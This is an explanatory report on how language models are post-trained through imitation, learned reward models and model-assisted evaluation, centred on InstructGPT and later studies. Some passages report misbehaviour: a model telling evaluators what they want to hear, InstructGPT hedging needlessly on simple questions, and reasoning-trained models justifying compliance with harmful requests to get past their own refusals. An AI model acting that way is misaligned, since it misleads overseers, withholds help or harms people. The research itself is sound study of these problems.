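# Combining imitation, reward modelling and model-assisted evaluation in training language models

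## The three training signals and how they connect

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build their chat assistants from such models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. In post-training, developers train the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training relies on three kinds of signal from people: examples of good answers for the model to imitate, a reward learned from people's judgments of the model's own answers, and judgments that people make with help from another model.

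OpenAI combined imitation and a learned reward to train InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Model-assisted evaluation was still a research plan at that point, and InstructGPT did not use it.

### What a pretrained model lacks

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pretrained model continuing the words "Someone opened the". The model outputs one probability for "door", another for "chair", and so on through its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks a word and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process doesn't favour answering a question over continuing it in some other plausible way.

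Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example of the result to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. A user asks GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well respond with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then one about the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, since the user's request could easily be one line in a list of similar requests on a web page.

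Pretraining often gives a model the knowledge it needs to answer a prompt, even when its response is poor. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Llama 3.1 405B, a strong pretrained model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly produced George W. Bush, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because the extra training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining and could not teach the model much that was new.

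### One prompt through the pipeline

This example uses the moon-landing request as its prompt. The answers are invented, but every step except the last follows the procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

A labeller, a person hired for the work, writes a good answer saying that three astronauts flew to the Moon in a rocket, that two of them walked on it, and that it was so dusty they left footprints. This answer is a **demonstration**, a response that an expert writes or performs for the model to imitate. Training adjusts the model to make each successive word of the answer more probable. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation.

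The model being trained is called the **policy**, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Before fine-tuning, the policy gave a high probability to another request and a low one to a story about astronauts. After fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations across many kinds of prompts, it gives the story a higher probability than the request, and it tends to favour answers over further requests on new prompts too.

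Imitation teaches a policy the format of an answer, but a policy that copied the labellers perfectly would write only as well as they do. Few labellers, for example, can write children's stories very well. People also have to write every demonstration from scratch.

So the labeller now judges answers instead of writing them. The policy generates several answers to the prompt. One is accurate but dwells on the descent stage of the lunar module, and another is charming but says the astronauts stayed for a month. The labeller marks the better of the two, and that record is a **comparison**. The labeller doesn't need to be good at writing bedtime stories to do this, but does need to know that nobody stayed on the Moon for a month.

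Training produces far more answers than people could compare by hand. A **reward model** is trained on the comparisons they do make until it can give any response, including one nobody has compared, a score that predicts human preference.

**Reinforcement learning** uses the reward model's scores to train the policy. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards answers that score well. Nobody has to write example answers or judge new ones during this loop, so it can run over thousands of prompts. The combination of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

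The scores are only predictions, however, and they deserve least trust on text unlike anything the labellers compared. If the labellers happened to like a cheerful tone, the policy might drift towards answers made mostly of exclamation marks. Developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually a fixed copy of the SFT model. They measure the movement as **KL divergence**:

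D(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same response, and the sum runs over all responses. Suppose a café customer used to order coffee 90% of the time and tea 10% of the time, and now orders each half the time. The divergence of the new habit from the old one is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An unchanged habit would give zero, and ordering only tea would give 2.3. Large values come from responses that were rare under the reference model, which are also the ones where the reward model has the least training data. Imitation therefore gives the policy its starting point and later helps keep the policy close to it.

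Reward modelling still depends on the labeller's ability to judge the outputs. If the user asks for a three-hundred-page history of the Apollo programme instead of the bedtime story, a labeller with one afternoon to compare two manuscripts cannot tell which has its facts right, and will probably judge by style. In **assisted evaluation**, a model helps the labeller, who still makes the decision. The model might summarise the chapters, find sources for the claims or point out mistakes. The resulting comparisons train the reward model in the same way as unassisted ones, so the rest of the pipeline can stay the same.

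### InstructGPT, the first worked instance

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied imitation and RLHF to the broad mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test that partly measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content. Each of the three training stages used its own set of prompts.

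The imitation data consisted of 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Labellers wrote the demonstrations and also most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their input as an instruction. The set contained somewhat fewer distinct instructions than prompts, since the researchers built several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

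The researchers trained the reward model on 33,207 prompts, about four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses. This is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because a ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. Reinforcement learning used another 31,144 prompts, all from customers and none with a human label. The researchers trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them, partly because training was unstable for larger reward models.

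The main test again measured preference. Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points). When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (± 4), so prompting closed only part of the gap. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Labellers also chose InstructGPT over the model trained only to imitate demonstrations about 73% of the time, which shows that training on comparisons added a good deal to imitation.

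The pipeline trains for labellers' preferences, so a win on those preferences mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the result held more widely. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have suited the older model. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented material in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. This is better evidence of real improvement than a preference alone, although it still came from labellers' ratings. In none of these checks did the customers themselves judge the outputs. The labellers had to guess what a stranger had wanted from a prompt, and they agreed with one another in only about 73% of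 comparisons.

InstructGPT's tendency to hedge on simple questions shows how an instruction to labellers can affect later stages of training. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest InstructGPT model responded that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their guidelines caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about what one knows. Labellers would then have favoured answers that hedged, the reward model trained on their choices would have scored such answers higher, and reinforcement learning would have amplified the pattern in the policy.

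### Where the parts came from

Reward modelling began with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot whose body is unlike a human's. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. Each judgment took three to five seconds. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

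Comparisons need to be collected throughout training, as the policy changes. When the researchers gathered them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and a policy for the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined learning from human comparisons with imitation, and its results support the division of labour in the later language pipeline. The combination beat pure imitation in at least seven of nine Atari games and reached superhuman scores in two, which imitation alone should not be able to do. But comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, a game that demands long exploration, because a policy that starts from random moves never reaches anything worth comparing.

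The same experiments complicate the common claim that comparisons are cheaper than demonstrations. Comparisons require less skill from people, but they carry little information, which Ibarz and colleagues estimate at a few hundred bits per hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Most of these runs used a simulated judge that read the true game score, so the saving is less certain with real people, who make mistakes. Still, the results suggest that developers should collect some demonstrations first and then switch to comparisons, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

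All of this depends on a judge who can tell good from bad. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They draw an analogy to computer science, where known algorithms can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They make an exception for bare yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is about as hard as finding it unless the user also asks for an explanation that the judge can check.

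Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot evaluate on their own. Developers first train an agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling, on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps people judge a more capable agent A₂, A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. Each assistant's task must be easier than the one it helps to judge. One of the proposal's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop, and the user uses these reports to judge the novel. Most educated people could do any of those jobs, so people can also train the assistants to do them.

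Leike and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in the scheme. First, the checks must cover everything that matters, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect of the work in an arbitrary direction. Second, mistakes could compound, with a slightly wrong A₁ leading people to train a more seriously wrong A₂. They left open whether such errors grow or die out along the chain. This question is important because people contribute a smaller share of the evaluation at every step.

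OpenAI adopted the idea as company strategy a few months after InstructGPT. *Our approach to alignment research*, published in August 2022, states that OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The method relies on people being able to evaluate accurately what a system does. Where they cannot, as with finding every flaw in a large codebase, a model might learn to tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI still called human feedback "a core building block" of the proposals it found most promising, and based its main direction on recursive reward modelling. It already had prototypes: a model that summarised the chapters of a book so that people could judge a summary of the whole, one that supplied quotes and links for checking facts, and one whose written criticisms helped people find 50% more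 flaws. OpenAI also warned that such assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant.

Since then the pipeline has grown, and in the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one of several components of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches format and basic instruction-following, RLHF mainly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and a newer stage uses verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as a unit test or a known answer. Tasks with such a check don't need a human judge, but novels, advice and most research reports have no equivalent, so the quality of their reward still depends on the person comparing the answers.

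| Stage | What people supply | What is learned | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text written for other purposes | Probabilities for the next word | The model continues a prompt and may never answer it |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | A policy that responds in the right format | The skill and time of the demonstrators |
| Reward modelling | Comparisons of the policy's answers | A score that predicts preference | The judges' competence, and how closely new answers resemble those compared |
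| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, with no new labels | A policy that scores higher | Errors in the reward model, which the KL penalty only contains |
| Assisted evaluation | Comparisons made with a model's help | A reward for work too hard to judge alone | Errors and omissions of the assistant |

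## Imitation of expert demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model the same way as pretraining, but on answers that somebody wrote or selected as good examples. Most of its strengths and weaknesses depend on who supplied those answers.

### From a prompt to a loss

Developers start with prompts that resemble what users will ask. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. Once customers' prompts came in, the researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal details.

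Labellers then wrote answers, skipping any prompt that was very unclear. The researchers trained them, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The instructions matter because the model learns to imitate the labellers' answers. For example, when a user asked for something potentially harmful, labellers prioritised helping the user, although the researchers ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in their final evaluation.

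If a task has a definite answer, a program can check the demonstrations. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, had a model generate several solutions to each maths problem and kept only those with the correct final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning can still pass this check.

Software then joins each prompt and answer into one text, adds special markers where each speaker's turn starts and ends, and splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Because each answer ends with a marker, the model learns to stop when it has finished, which pretrained models often fail to do.

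Developers usually mask the prompt, meaning that the model reads its tokens but they don't count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write responses rather than prompts. In *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, Lambert says that for longer conversations, developers can count either only the assistant's last reply or all its replies. Counting them all gets more training out of each conversation, but it also teaches the model to imitate any early reply that the user had to correct.

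For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = − Σₜ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives the demonstrator's next token, given the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens. Suppose a demonstration begins "Three astronauts flew", and the policy gives these words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss on them is 1.61 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 4.6 nats. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce this loss. If the probability of "flew" rises to 0.4 and the others stay the same, the loss falls to 3.2 nats.

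Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes over their demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop, but reward model scores and human preference ratings kept improving. The loss measures how well the policy predicts one labeller's exact words, and a reader may be just as happy with a differently worded answer.

### Why the policy copies mistakes

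Suppose that 100 labellers explain the moon landing. Ninety correctly say that two astronauts walked on the Moon, and ten say that all three did. If q is the probability that the policy gives the wrong version, its average loss on this point is

−0.9 · ln(1 − q) − 0.1 · ln q

The loss is lowest, at 0.33 nats, when q = 0.1, which means the policy makes the mistake exactly as often as the labellers do. A policy that made the mistake only 1% of the time would have a higher loss, 0.47 nats, and the loss grows without limit as q approaches zero.

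For any set of demonstrations, the average loss equals a constant plus D(p ‖ π), the KL divergence of the demonstrators' distribution p from the policy π. This divergence becomes very large if demonstrators sometimes write a response, good or bad, that the policy almost never gives.

The policy also reproduces disagreement between demonstrators. If half of them answer in two sentences and half write a page, the policy learns to do each half the time. Developers can have the policy always pick its most probable next token, which suppresses rare mistakes but not the ones most demonstrators make.

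Reinforcement learning uses a different objective, which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set beside the imitation loss:

L = − E[ A(x, y) · ln π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

E is the average over responses that the policy itself produces. The advantage A measures how much better a response scores than others to the same prompt. A poor response has a negative advantage, so training makes it less likely. Imitation has no negative term, and a policy trained only on good answers never learns which answers to avoid.

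Training on bad demonstrations can make a model worse. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, on two sets of short solutions to the same roughly 20,000 maths problems. People wrote the first set, which was of mixed quality and often skipped steps. A model wrote the second set, and a program checked its answers. Accuracy on a standard maths test was 77.8% before training, 74.8% after training on the human solutions and 82.4% after training on the model's. On a programming test, training on the human solutions cut accuracy from 37.5% to 20.4%.

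### Compounding error

The policy learns to predict each token from text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use it predicts each token from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes that no demonstrator would have made. A learner driver who had only watched experts stay in their lane would have a similar problem, because they would never have seen how to recover after drifting off the road.

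Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound on this effect that Ross and Bagnell had proved. A task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert reaches, the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. The learner's expected total cost is then at most

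expert's cost + εT²

The model can make a mistake at each of T steps, with average probability ε, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, mistakes could spoil an average of up to 0.001 × 100² = 10 of the 100 steps. If mistakes never led to further mistakes, the average would be only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence from its own earlier outputs. The formula describes a program that, after one slip, stays wrong until a second slip happens to correct it. With the same ε and T, it makes about 4.7 mistakes on average. At T = 1,000 and the same ε, the bound reaches 1,000, which is a mistake at every step. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore gives the bound as the smaller of T and εT².

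Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then attempts the task. The expert labels every situation the learner encountered with the right action. The learner then retrains on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats. With DAgger, the extra cost is of order uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.1.

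The improvement depends on the learner being able to recover from errors. A driver who drifts can steer back, so u is small. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. This is why *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* concludes that consulting the expert during training can't beat plain imitation in the worst case. Also, ε now measures errors in situations the learner reaches, where the learner may well make more errors.

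For a language model, each token is a step, so a long answer has thousands of steps. Applying DAgger with human experts would mean asking a doctor, for example, to take over the model's half-finished answers, mistakes included, and supply the next word each time, which hardly anyone would pay for. A cheaper partial remedy is to use demonstrations that include recoveries. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on solutions with long chains of thought, which are written reasoning with false starts, checks and backtracking. The model then solved 66% of problems from a hard maths competition, compared with 17% when it was trained on the same final solutions without the reasoning. Some of this gain probably comes from having more room to work, so it isn't a clean measurement of the effect of recoveries.

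### Expert time and unfamiliar facts

Expert time is expensive, and some fields have few experts. Lambert notes that just after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a state-of-the-art model. Models now write most demonstrations, but he still sees a need for human ones on new kinds of task, such as professional work in healthcare and law. Labellers without training are also least useful in these fields.

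Some tasks have no human demonstrator. A search program can sometimes provide the demonstrations instead, as with a small Sokoban puzzle, but no such program exists for writing a reliable 300-page history.

A less obvious problem arises when a demonstration relies on facts the model did not learn in pretraining. For example, a labeller who has read a biography of Neil Armstrong may mention a detail that was rare or absent in the pretraining data. A long-standing conjecture is that imitating such answers trains the model to make unsupported claims.

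Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model. They asked the model each factual question many times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and got worse at other questions as it learned them. A simple equation captured most of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86):

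accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is 40.6% when the model learns only the known half and 36.4% when it learns all of it. In the most extreme test, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts. Accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably was 95.6% when they stopped early and 55.8% when they trained to the end. Stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts avoided most of the loss of accuracy.

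Two years later, in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a cause and a better remedy. They taught small models invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. After a million invented facts, models that had learned the plausible names lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy on real places, while those that had learned the codes lost at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. If the damage came from practice at asserting unfamiliar things, the codes should have done as much harm as the names.

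Their remedy, self-distillation, adds a KL penalty to the imitation loss that keeps the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. The penalty cut the forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty. On ordinary instruction data, it reduced forgetting from 7.4 points to 1.7.

These experiments measure whether a model forgets what it knew, so they don't settle whether fine-tuning encourages it to guess about things it never knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier analysis which found that it does. When asked about something unfamiliar, fine-tuned models responded in the style of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. The original conjecture may therefore still be right about questions on unfamiliar subjects.

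### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the case against imitation that later researchers have disputed most. In one task, a model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. In the other task, the model navigated city streets using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

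Chu and colleagues started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some SFT. They trained one copy with more SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using equal computation. On the text version of the card game with new rules, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with reinforcement learning and fell to 3.4% with more SFT. The gap was far larger in navigation, where the share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with more SFT.

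The card result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The reinforcement learning setup let the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With ten rounds of checking, accuracy under the new rules improved by 6 points, but with one round it improved by only 0.5. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning failed on the card game without some supervised fine-tuning first, because the pretrained model rambled instead of giving answers the checker could score.

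Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argued that the problem lay in the training prompts. Every prompt in such experiments states the same rule, so the model can ignore it. To test this, they trained models to play Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4. The models failed every time. In a second test, the prompt still asked for numbers, but the game accepted only the original words. One model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still play but was ignoring the new instruction.

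The remedy was to give the commands different random names in each training prompt. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Original commands | Commands renamed 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied command names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied command names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
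| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the failure to follow new instructions, and demonstrations of reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But Lin and colleagues got the reasoning from a model they had first trained on the task with reinforcement learning. Their results show that imitation can pass on a general skill, but not that a developer could have produced that skill without reinforcement learning.

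The same qualification applies to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on maths and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those other tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem. When the researchers gave SFT the same total, about 138,000 solutions including wrong ones, it roughly matched reinforcement learning. SFT did better still when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods, which small sets tend to miss.

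Ren and colleagues found that some earlier studies had also stopped training too soon. After one pass through their maths demonstrations, Qwen3-14B had improved little at other subjects and got worse at some. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% in graduate-level science. The smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, copied the length of the reasoning but got almost no better at the problems.

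Training on long reasoning made models comply with harmful requests more often, and they often justified doing so with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31% after training on the same solutions without the reasoning and 6% before either kind of training. None of the demonstrations dealt with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for a way past any obstacle, including their own refusals.

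*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists studies on both sides of the argument. But the replies make it hard to argue that imitation leads only to memorisation. The variety, quantity and origin of the demonstrations account for much of the difference that Chu and colleagues saw.

Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage over imitation in that it makes a model forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models on maths, science questions and using software tools, then tested them on unrelated skills. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability than those trained on demonstrations. They traced this difference to the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. A model that learns from its own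 responses tends to reach a solution close to what it already does, while training on demonstrations can lead it to a distant one.

They checked this with a small image classifier that had to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Imitation trained the classifier to copy one arbitrary choice of digits, and it forgot more than it did under reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead used demonstrations with the correct labels closest to what the classifier already tended to output, it forgot less than under reinforcement learning. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. Both studies found that SFT on responses from a model trained by reinforcement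 learning causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT, so the source of the text has a considerable effect on forgetting, whatever the exact role of KL divergence.

### Where demonstrations come from now

According to Lambert, developers usually create model-written demonstrations by starting with good prompts, often written by people, and asking a strong model for variations on them. The same model or another one then writes the responses. This easily produces ten times as much data. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of demonstrations from 2024, had about 300 million tokens. Olmo 3's set, about a year later, had about 20 billion.

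Distillation trains one model, the learner, on the output of another, the teacher. It removes most of the cost of expert time, and filtering removes many of the teacher's mistakes where a program can check the answers. Where a program can't check them, the learner copies the teacher's mistakes as it would a labeller's. A stronger teacher has learned more facts that are new to the learner, so the problem that Gekhman and colleagues studied remains. Compounding error also remains, because the learner still trains only on the teacher's text.

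Solutions from the strongest model aren't always the best training data. Hou and colleagues compared solutions from a larger model with solutions from a version of the learner that had been through reinforcement learning. Both improved maths about equally, but the second set led to better results on other kinds of reasoning. Text from a closely related model is more like what the learner would write, and it probably contains fewer unfamiliar facts. But such a model can't demonstrate much that the learner can't already do, which may be why adding some solutions from the larger model helped.

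On-policy distillation deals with compounding error more directly. The learner writes a response, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

E[ Σₜ D( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ) ], with y drawn from π

This is close to DAgger, with a model in place of the expert. The teacher model provides guidance on the learner's own unfinished and faulty text, work that would be too tedious for a person to do.

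The KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in ordinary imitation, with the learner's distribution first. Suppose a teacher makes the mistake about the three moonwalkers 10% of the time. A learner that never made it would have an infinite loss under ordinary imitation, but here its loss is ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have the lowest loss, zero, so the method reduces the penalty for leaving out a mistake but doesn't reward leaving it out.

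Kaplan and colleagues describe a variant called SDFT, in which the teacher has an expert's demonstration in its prompt while it scores the learner's text. One human example can then guide many of the learner's own attempts.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and many companies don't release those probabilities for their best models. The teacher's predictions may also be poor after the learner makes a strange mistake, since the teacher may never have been trained on similar text either. The method also requires a teacher that can do the task. When no person or model can do it well, developers have to rely on someone who can recognise a better attempt.

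## Learning a reward from human comparisons

A reward model learns from comparisons, and many of its faults come from how little each comparison records.

### From ranked responses to a score

The SFT model answers the same prompt several times, and random sampling makes the answers differ. Ouyang and colleagues took most of the responses for InstructGPT's reward model from SFT models, and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Labellers therefore judged the kind of text that the reward model would later score.

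The labellers rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt from best to worst. The interface allowed ties, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training.

A reward model starts out as a language model, whose last layer produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace this layer with one that produces a single number, which is the score r(x, y) the network gives to a complete response y to a prompt x.

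The rest of the network keeps what it learned earlier, which affects how well it scores answers. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting points. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is strong at maths, scored maths answers better than Llama-based models ten times their size.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison records a winner, but the network scores one response at a time. To connect the two, developers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a positive strength s, and assumes that

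P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A is three times as strong as B, it wins three times out of four. A network can output negative numbers too, so developers treat its score as the logarithm of the strength, which makes s = exp(r). Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same. Training adjusts the network to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If an evaluator preferred response y_w to response y_l, the loss on that pair is

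loss = − ln σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Suppose the accurate answer about the moon landing scores 2.0, and the charming one in which the astronauts stay for a month scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the accurate answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 82%. If the labeller does, the loss is −ln 0.818 = 0.20. If the labeller chooses the charming answer, the loss is −ln 0.182 = 1.70. Training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other. The gradient with respect to the scores is about four and a half times larger in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make.

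If 100 labellers judged this pair and 82 chose the accurate answer, the average loss would be lowest when that answer scored about 1.5 higher than the other. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how often people choose the higher-scoring answer.

The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same results as 2.0 and 0.5. Adding one constant to the score of every answer about the Moon and a different constant to every answer about tax wouldn't change the loss either, so a higher score for a tax answer doesn't show that it is better than a Moon answer. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting all the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The scale isn't arbitrary, because doubling every score would increase the gap from 1.5 to 3.0 and the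 prediction from 82% to 95%.

A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the same responses recurred in separate updates. They fixed this by putting all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Training also took less computation, because the network processed each of the nine responses once instead of running again for each of the 36 pairs.

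### How well the scores predict people

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another in 72.6% of comparisons (± 1.5 points). Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out labellers with 69.6%.

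These accuracies look low partly because no model can predict every choice when people disagree. Even a model that always picked the more popular response would be wrong whenever a labeller preferred the other one. If labellers are interchangeable, agreement of 72.6% implies that the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%. The lower limit applies if labellers all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, and the upper limit applies if the level of disagreement is the same on every pair. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been almost as accurate as its data allowed, or more than ten points short.

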